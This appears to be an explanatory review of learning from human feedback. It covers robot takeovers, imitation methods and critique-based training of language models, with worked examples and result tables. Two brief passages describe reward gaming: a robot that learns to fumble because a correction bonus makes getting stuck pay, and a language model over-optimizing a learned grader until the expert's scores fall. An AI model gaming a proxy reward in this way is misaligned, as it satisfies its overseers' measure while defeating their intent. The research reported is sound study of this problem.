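The numbers θ determine the policy π, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and giving no feedback leaves θ unchanged. A trainer can therefore stop praising a learned behaviour without weakening it.

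MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both methods worked. With COACH the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or hiding from it, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER it learned only three and tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones.

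They then set up a case in which TAMER reliably forgot. The trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer praised it once, it drove forward. If the robot had predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single press worth 1 would be lower than predicted and could pull the prediction for staying below 3. In COACH, the same press makes staying more likely.

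COACH also lets the trainer reward a whole sequence of actions. A press of 1 mostly affects very recent movements and has about a fifth as much effect on those a second earlier. A press of 4 affects movements much further back. The trainer used this feedback to copy a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball and then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder. After one press of 4, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this task because it can't apply feedback to such a long history of actions.

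How well COACH performs depends on what the trainer's feedback measures. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that it reaches a policy that no small change can improve if the feedback follows the Q-values or the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still behave suboptimally when feedback is based on reward, the desired policy, or even the advantage. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three types of feedback.

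### Praise as evidence about the best action

Griffith and colleagues' method, *policy shaping*, treats "good" as a claim that the action was the best one, which may be wrong. Let *C* be the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and Δ the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action. The probability that the action is right is then

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

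Suppose a teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and has approved of the left door two more times than they have disapproved. The probability that left is correct is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The odds are even before any feedback. Each approval multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each disapproval divides them by 4, so two net approvals give odds of 16 to 1. If the teacher is right only half the time (*C* = 0.5), they are guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however much feedback they give.

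The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own, which come from the task reward. If its experience so far gives the left door a probability of only 0.3, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for left and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for right. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the left door a probability of 0.87. With strong enough evidence from the task reward, the agent can still favor a different action from the one the teacher favors.

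The formula treats every press as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again. Two approvals from the same person may therefore justify a confidence below 0.94.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher who knew the best action in every state. They compared it with adding feedback to the reward and with *action biasing*, which adds a bonus for approved actions only when the agent chooses an action. The table shows the total reward over 300 games, scaled so that 0 is the reward of an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

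| Simulated feedback | Game | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| After every action, always right | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| After half of actions, 80% right | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| After half of actions, 80% right | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Policy shaping was clearly better with perfect feedback, but with imperfect feedback it came last in Pac-Man. Its main practical advantage is its single setting, *C*, which doesn't depend on the size of the task. When the researchers left every method's settings unchanged for a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, policy shaping still helped, but the other methods had almost no effect.

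Someone still has to estimate *C*. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these tests but is risky when feedback is rare, because one mistaken approval then makes a wrong action look certain to be right. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, later used a neural network to apply feedback to similar situations. In simulated experiments, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

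### How real teachers behave

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 human teachers. The teachers all judged the same recorded games to make the comparison fair. The researchers then trained agents with each person's feedback, assuming it was right 70 per cent of the time. All agents eventually learned to play perfectly, so the average score over the first 1,000 games mainly measures how fast they learned.

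| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People taught the learner better than the simulated teacher did, which the researchers hadn't expected. The simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and criticised moves that belonged to others, whereas people accepted several, so a better simulated teacher might well have beaten them.

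Human teachers stayed silent about 30 per cent of the time, so what they meant by silence mattered. Telling them that the agent would take silence as approval removed much of the benefit of their feedback. This may have led them to press "correct" less often, because the instructions told them to press it only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action.

Fading feedback also causes trouble outside the laboratory. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a program in an online chat room that learned from many users' feedback by treating it as reward, and whose developers reported problems as the feedback dwindled. An agent that maximizes praise can't easily distinguish a decline in its own performance from users getting used to it.

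People also praise a learner for reasons unrelated to its last action. Cederborg and colleagues describe teachers who used praise to encourage the learner or to comment on what they hoped it would do next. In one earlier study, people who had a separate button for encouragement were less likely to use the feedback button to encourage the agent, and the agent learned better. Najar and Chetouani report a similar improvement when teachers had a separate way to suggest future actions.

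### Choosing the better of two clips

It is hard to judge a single movement of a robot with many joints, but easier to say which of two short clips looks better. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. A model learned to give each moment a reward so that the clip people preferred had the higher total. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

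$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 3 and 2, this is about 0.73. The agent then practises with the learned reward, a proxy for the person's judgment. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most.

The method required human feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions, but the agent needed more practice. Warnell and colleagues put this at about 10 million simulated steps, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER.

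### Suggesting actions on a budget

A teacher can also suggest the agent's next action, but this requires someone to keep watching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied when a teacher should give advice if it can make only a fixed number of suggestions. Their teacher was another agent that had already learned the task. It could see the student's state and actions but not the student's Q-values.

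They compared four ways of spending the budget. The teacher could:

- give all its suggestions at the start
- save them for important situations
- save them for important situations in which the student was about to make a mistake, after the student announced its next move
- do the same but predict the student's move from its past behaviour

They defined the importance of a situation as the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values. If Pac-Man's possible moves are worth 500, 495 and 490 points, the importance is 10 and the choice hardly matters. If one move is worth 500 and another, which leads into a ghost, is worth 100, the importance is 400. A teacher with a threshold of 200 gives advice only in the second situation.

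In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one long game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. Some students saw the game through seven carefully designed measurements, which allowed strong play but took longer to master. When teacher and student both used these measurements, suggestions given at the start were not significantly better than no advice. The same number of suggestions helped when the teacher saved them for important situations, and helped most when it used them to correct mistakes. The best teachers spread their suggestions over 20 to 100 games.

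Students with 16 simpler measurements had less to learn. They gained a lot from early suggestions, and the best teachers gave them most of their advice in the first ten games. Waiting is therefore not always better, although corrections still helped these students more than suggestions given at the start.

Predicting mistakes worked well in Pac-Man, where the teacher correctly guessed about 80 per cent of students' moves in most tests. In Mountain Car, with a limit of 100 suggestions, the teacher guessed only about half correctly, and predicting mistakes was no longer better than saving advice for important situations.

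A student could also outperform its teacher. Teachers with the simpler measurements averaged about 2,600 points, but their suggestions still helped students that went on to score around 3,800. The students treated a suggestion as lucky exploration and learned from the reward that followed. For this to work well, Torrey and Taylor had to start the students with low Q-values, because a student with high starting values put off repeating the suggested action while it still had untried ones to explore.

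These results probably overstate how well the method works. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best. Their teacher had a complete set of Q-values for calculating importance, and it could watch hundreds of games without getting tired. A person would have to estimate importance without those values. Golivand and colleagues' 2025 agent avoids part of this problem by choosing when to ask for advice, but it asks when it is most uncertain, which may not be when a mistake would do the most harm.

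## Demonstrations and human takeovers

Suggesting one action at a time works in a video game with four moves, but it isn't feasible for a robot arm pushing a memory card into its slot. Instead, a person can demonstrate the task by steering the arm remotely while the robot records what it senses and how the person moves it. In a *takeover*, which most papers call an intervention, the robot works by itself and a person takes control when it goes wrong.

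### Why copies drift

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a network to predict the person's action from what the robot senses. This method, usually called *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. A weakness is that the network's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike mistakes in labelling pictures. A car that steers slightly wrong gets a different view of the road. If the person always drove in the middle of the lane, no demonstration covers the view from near the edge. The network's next action is then a guess, which may take the car further out.

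*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast such errors can add up. If a copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and everything the copy does after its first mistake is also wrong. It then makes an average of 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and 37 over 100 steps. A copy that always recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 1.

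More demonstrations of good driving may lower ε, but they still don't show how to get back from the edge. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects this information by letting the learner make its mistakes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
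3. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to the second step.

After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that did best in a separate test. The extra cost is now at most about *uT*ε. The factor *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on, and ε is the error rate in the situations the learners reached, which may be higher than on the expert's own route. If the expert could always steer back to the middle at a cost of 3, a policy with an ε of 0.01 would have an extra cost of at most about 3 over 100 steps. But if a mistake sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

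### Letting the person take the wheel

A planning program can supply the expert actions DAgger needs indefinitely, and Ross and colleagues used one as the expert for a Mario game. People find this harder. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that in the simplest version, the car follows the learner's policy while the person turns a wheel that has no effect. People steer by watching how the car responds, so their steering gets worse when the car doesn't respond to it. In another version, the car follows either the expert or the learner at each step, chosen at random with weighted odds. This can feel to the driver like a delay in the steering, and people who sense that they have lost some control tend to overcorrect.

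In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive, takes over when the car seems unsafe, and has sole control until they hand it back. The algorithm adds only the actions from these takeovers to its data, so it collects recoveries by someone who can feel the car respond.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Every method started from the same policy, trained to copy 10,000 recorded actions, and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control rose from 15 per cent to more than half. The researchers suspect that the driver gave worse answers because the steering seemed delayed. HG-DAgger suits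 only tasks where a person can spot danger and react in time.

The timing of a takeover is also informative, because it suggests that the robot had just done something wrong. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) still trained a robot by copying, but gave less weight to the robot's own actions just before a takeover and more to the person's corrections. With this method, success rates were 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than with the best earlier methods.

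### Using human data without copying it

A reinforcement learner can treat a demonstration as experience instead of as a set of correct answers. The Q-learning update is the same whoever chose the action. In the five-room example, one recording of a person walking through the correct doors gives the robot a success it would otherwise have to find by luck. Each time the robot replays the recording, the reward reaches one room further back, so after four replays the robot prefers the correct door in every room. With 21 rooms, 20 replays achieve what would otherwise take about a million attempts.

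The robot can also improve on the recording. Suppose the person took a detour through two extra rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.59 at the start and the direct route is worth 0.729, so once the robot discovers the direct route, it learns higher Q-values for that route. Training a policy to copy the person would instead penalise every departure from the detour.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL on this principle. It trains real robot arms from camera images in five steps:

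1. The operator steers the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. The researchers train a classifier on these to recognise success. It is usually more than 95 per cent accurate, and its verdict is the reward, 1 for success and 0 for anything else.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
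3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves the arm when pushed or twisted.
4. Everything from practice goes into a second buffer, and the takeovers also go into the demonstration buffer. The learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, each step in the first turns up ten times as often.
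5. The operator steps in often at first, then less often and more briefly, until the robot needs no help.

Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because they make the Q-values too high and learning unstable. Their robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on all 12 tasks in tests of 100 trials each. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6 hours. The table shows six of the tasks and the average.

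| Task | Hours of training | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | | 49.7% | 100% |

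For ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, so the comparison mainly measures what the robot gains by learning from rewards instead of copying. The other two tasks, the Jenga tower and the pan, are too fast for takeovers, so the researchers trained the imitation policies on 50 demonstrations for the tower and 200 for the pan. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, so its training favors finishing quickly, an incentive that imitation training lacks.

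### Demonstrations without takeovers

Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the human data on three of the tasks.

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never learned any of the tasks, even though it still had a reward based on human examples of success. In the dashboard task, 200 demonstrations were no better than none. Two arms have to grasp the part, lift it, turn it and line up several pins at once, and a small error in any of these movements can lead to a position that no demonstration covers. A takeover starts from such a position, which is the same advantage that DAgger has over plain copying. The result suggests that this advantage matters for reinforcement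 learning too.

Flipping needed no takeovers because the motion is short and fast, and the robot hardly adjusts it along the way, so there are fewer chances to drift. But demonstrations alone were not enough. A policy that copied 200 of them succeeded 46 per cent of the time, no better than one that copied 20 (47 per cent). The rest of the improvement came from practice with the reward.

The table doesn't show which kind of help takes less of a person's time. At about 10 seconds each, 200 demonstrations take a little over half an hour to record, not counting resets. Supervising all of the dashboard training takes an operator two hours.

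The researchers also gave 200 demonstrations to three other reinforcement learning methods that stay closer to the person's behaviour. One, which penalises the robot for departing from the demonstrations, succeeded 8, 18 and 72 per cent of the time on the three tasks. Another, which learns small adjustments to a copied policy, reached 97 per cent on flipping but 0 on the other two because the copied policy was too poor a starting point. The third combines a copied policy with a learned one and scored 75, 0 and 95 per cent.

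### How good people's corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over from a robot and whether their corrections are good. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its Q-values to grade every action.

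People took over when the robot's situation had stopped improving or had been getting worse for a while. Its last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. A rule based on recent progress identified 61 per cent of takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on a single bad action. But fewer than one in five of the progress rule's predictions were right, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

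The corrections were often poor. The person's action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. After an average takeover action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than before.

These figures may understate people's skill. An object can often be gripped from the left or the right, and a person who prefers one side gets a low grade if the reference policy has only mastered the other. The participants also worked from two camera views on a screen and couldn't rotate the gripper.

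The findings also cast doubt on experiments with simulated teachers, which often step in after a single bad action. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a teacher of that kind, HG-DAgger performed better than it did with real people. With a simulated teacher that stepped in when progress stalled and made imperfect corrections, six learning methods ranked in the same order as with four human supervisors.

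### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

If a third or more of the corrections are worse than what the robot was about to do, copying them all is risky, but ignoring them wastes the good ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, which adds a bonus to every step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person did, and the robot then learns from the task reward whether it works.

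A bonus like this can easily reward the wrong thing. Suppose a robot can either grip a memory card squarely, which is worth 0.7, or fumble and get stuck. When it gets stuck, a person steps in with a correction. The correction is worth 0.4 for the task and earns a bonus of 0.5, which raises its Q-value to 0.9. Once the robot favours that correction, the stuck position also looks worth 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, fumbling is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, more than the square grip, so the robot learns to fumble, much as the bicycle learned to ride in circles.

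Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of every Q-value:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The arrows mean that training moves the left side towards the right. The bonus *b* is 0 unless a person was in control, and *a′* is the action the robot's policy would take next. The policy learns from the second, optimistic estimate, but both estimates use the first, the task estimate, to value the next situation. The person's correction still gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, but fumbling gets only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, because the task estimate of the stuck position contains no bonus. The robot therefore prefers the square grip but has a reason to try the correction if it gets stuck.

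In a 20-by-20 grid with an unreliable helper, a single estimate spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two estimates, it found the goal. In simulated robot tasks, success with two estimates stayed about the same for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while success with one fell as the bonus grew. If the person steps in less over time, takeovers become a smaller share of the stored experience and the bonus has less influence.

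Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other. Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL failed to learn within those limits, which suggests that it learns slowly from imperfect corrections. This doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's perfect scores, which came from different tasks and hours of training.

Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained robot model on two tasks for a pair of arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent. The same kind of training without the bonus reached 0 per cent on the backpack task and 30 per cent on the coffee task. It also needed more help, with 36 takeovers on the backpack task compared with 17 with Q-OIL. The coffee figures come from only 10 trials per method.

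Q-OIL's advantage depends on the corrections being flawed. When a simulated helper never failed, HG-DAgger was competitive.

### Hesitant operators and rough corrections

Takeovers are harder still on a humanoid robot with jointed hands. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot by moving their own body. Before taking over, the operator has to match the robot's pose, which is usually awkward because the robot is close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress.

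Copying these takeovers with HG-DAgger made the robot perform worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated. ROVE instead estimates how well things could go from each situation and compares the recorded actions with that estimate. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a failure carries a penalty of 500. Suppose half of the recorded attempts from some position have a total penalty of 100 and half have a total of 300. An ordinary estimate would be the average, 200. ROVE gives more weight to the better outcomes, and with nine times the weight, its estimate would be 120. By that standard, a slow or hesitant recovery counts as worse than expected. The policy learns which recorded actions scored well and which did not, and the robot then favours those that scored well.

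Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread into a toaster. The method also applies a penalty for failure to the robot's behaviour before a takeover. In one whiteboard test, placing this penalty at the start of the takeover, instead of after the operator's hesitation, lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent. With the earlier placement, the value estimate counted the hesitation as part of the recovery.

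Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison. At that moment, the person preferred their own action to the one the robot had proposed. Training pushes the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on how much better the person's action still looks:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{robot}})}}$$

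If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's current choice 0.3, β is about 0.62. If the robot's choice becomes just as good as the person's, β falls to 0.5, and if it becomes better by 0.5, β falls to 0.38. A bad correction therefore loses only some of its influence, and the ordinary task reward has to counter the rest. When the researchers removed that reward from the policy's training, success at pressing a bell fell from 100 to 34 per cent.

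On three real tasks (pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag), Mo and colleagues' method succeeded 100, 70 and 68 per cent of the time, compared with 98, 36 and 16 per cent for HIL-SERL. A rival method that partly copies takeovers did nearly as well on the sandbag, at 66 per cent. When the operator deliberately gave rough corrections, which moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal, the rival's success rate fell to 30 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Mo and colleagues' method.

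### Saving the operator's time

Even good corrections take a lot of human time if someone has to watch every attempt. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do much of the operator's work. It estimates how close the robot is to success and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. It then multiplies that total by the distance still to go to get the risk, so a pause counts for less near the end. Suppose the robot should gain 0.02 per step but makes no progress for 10 steps. If every step counts equally, the shortfall is 0.2. When the estimated closeness to success is 0.3, the remaining distance is 0.7 and the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. At 0.9, the risk is only 0.02.

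When the risk gets too high, the model searches its records of past takeovers for a similar difficulty and finds a good position that the robot reached afterwards. A separate recovery policy then steers the arm towards that position.

On five real tasks, this approach reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 per cent, and raised the average success rate from 81 to 88 per cent. The model needs earlier takeovers and recordings of successes and failures to learn from, and it may not help with problems that these records don't cover.

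HIL-SERL inserted memory cards successfully in 85 per cent of Deng and colleagues' trials, compared with 100 per cent in Luo and colleagues' original experiments. The two laboratories used different equipment, and Deng and colleagues ran only 20 trials per task.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, reduced human control much further, to 0.77 per cent of steps. Their system learns when to let the robot's own policy act and when to hand over to one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other is a program that combines ready-made movements for the task, such as reopening the gripper and grasping again. The system periodically makes the robot work without help, so that a reliable helper doesn't hide how much the robot has learned. In one task, the robot's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

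Average success was 89.7 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for both HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene. UniIntervene had earlier succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, but on this partly different set of tasks the two tied, though UniIntervene still needed much less human control. The amount of help HIL-SERL needs also varies widely between experiments. When the task was wiping a whiteboard, its operator controlled 30.5 per cent of steps in the first paper and 63.1 per cent in the second, so any percentage reduction in human control depends heavily on how readily the operator steps in.

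The robot in the newer system still had help in 56 per cent of its training steps, and nearly all of that help was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the program of ready-made movements and allowed no human takeovers, the success rate fell to 0 on both tasks they tested. That program now contained most of the knowledge that an operator would have supplied through the 3D mouse, and a new task would need its own program.

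## Written feedback for language models

A person can respond to a language model's answer by rewriting it, which is slow, or by scoring it, which is quick. Writing a critique takes longer than scoring but less time than rewriting, and the critique can identify the mistake and suggest a fix. It concerns one answer that the model has already given, whereas the English advice for soccer and Mario agents gave general rules for play.

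### What a score leaves out

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes fantasy and adventure books. One recommender suggests finance books, and another suggests books the reader has already finished. Both get the same low score, but the first should change genre and the second should suggest new titles. With only the score, each has to find the right change by trial and error.

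Language models usually learn from scores by comparing several answers to the same question. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method, the advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.125, so the right solution gets 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, so a slip in the last line also makes the correct steps before it less likely. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem only once in 100 tries, 92 per cent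 of groups of eight contain no right solution.

A critique can help a model solve problems that it repeatedly fails. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested this on problems that a model had failed on all four attempts, even after reinforcement learning. The model revised its answers using critiques and solved some of the problems, even when a critique only marked the answer as right or wrong.

But a critique in the conversation affects only the answers that follow, and sometimes it doesn't affect those either. *Seq@K* (2026) found that revisions often did not meet the critic's requests, and that some models resubmitted a failed program unchanged. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use software tools. Seeing a failed command and its error message made all six more likely to write the same command again. They repeated it exactly in 19 per cent of cases, mostly because they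 tended to copy text already in the conversation.

A critique improves a model lastingly only if training uses it to change the model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by how much of the critique they keep. Some train on its full text, while others reduce it to a score for each step or to a preference between two answers, much like people's choices between video clips.

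### Getting the first answer right

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive critiques during training but not afterwards. The learner was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The learner answered a question, read a critique and answered again.

The simplest approach, plain multi-turn training, rewards both the first answer and the revised one, but it mostly improved the revised one. When a revised answer succeeds, the update makes that answer more likely in a conversation that contains the question, the failed answer and the critique. Little of this improvement carries over when a new user supplies only the question.

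Song and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the model to give the revised answer when it sees only the original question. It calculates each revision's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and the critiques make all four revisions right. The first attempts' average reward is 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from four good answers.

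A statistically exact version would also weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is multiplied across words, so if every word is 10 per cent less likely without the critique, a 100-word answer gets a weight of about 0.00003. Training with these weights was unstable, and leaving them out worked better.

The second remedy adds to multi-turn training by also training the model to predict the critique of its own answer. A failed answer earns no reward, but the model can still learn from each word of the critique. The table shows the quality of first answers, which the model writes without a critique.

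| Task | Before training | Score only | Plain multi-turn | Learning revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

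Plain multi-turn training beat score-only training on only one of the five tasks, Binary Matrix. The two remedies helped most on puzzles, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and much less on competition maths.

To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked less well. The critic was also far larger than the learner, so some of the gain probably came from what it knew about the problems. A human expert would have the same advantage but could not write critiques as fast.

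### Pooling failed attempts

Song and colleagues' learner revises each attempt separately. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the failures. Their system, GOLF, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, and a critic scores and criticizes each one.
2. The system puts all the failed answers and their critiques into a single prompt, and the model writes a group of new answers from it.
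3. If the original group did very badly, the system replaces one of its failed answers with a new answer that succeeded.
4. The model trains on the resulting group as if it had only seen the question. It also trains on the task of revising.

If all eight solutions to the maths problem fail, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. Once a successful revision replaces one of them, the advantages are 0.875 and −0.125 again, and the model can learn from the problem. Replacing solutions in every group, including groups that were already doing well, gave worse results.

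Measured in training steps, GOLF reached the final performance of a score-only method 2.1 to 2.3 times faster on three tests of general chat and instruction following (about 2.2 times on average). On programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, it was 1.5 times faster. The savings in computing time are probably smaller, because GOLF generates a second group of answers at each step.

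The failed answers provided useful information beyond what the critiques contained. On open-ended tasks, performance fell by 18.9 per cent without the critiques and by 12.2 per cent without the other attempts. On maths, it fell more without the other attempts (6.6 per cent) than without the critiques (4.9 per cent). One failed solution may contain a step that another lacks. The critic on the open-ended tasks was again Qwen3-235B. In maths, the critic had an unusual advantage because it was given the correct answers.

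### Expert critiques that train a grader

Both methods need a reward to tell which revisions succeeded. For a short story, the best available judge may be an expert who has time to read only a tiny share of what the model writes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used critiques from such an expert to train a grader, whose scores for the rest served as a proxy reward.

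The experiments covered two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. In both tasks, the grader started as a copy of the learner. In place of a human expert, a stronger model wrote a long critique of each piece and then scored it out of 100. The stronger model was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

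As a reference point, Ye and Benton let the expert score every answer during training, which took on the order of 100,000 expert samples. The expert's scores rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton measured each method that used fewer expert samples by the share of this increase it achieved, so a method that achieves 80 per cent on stories raises the score by about 31 points.

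An untrained grader, given the same instructions as the expert, recovered only 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans. At first, the expert's scores rose along with the grader's. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores had started to fall while the grader's kept rising, which is known as *over-optimization*.

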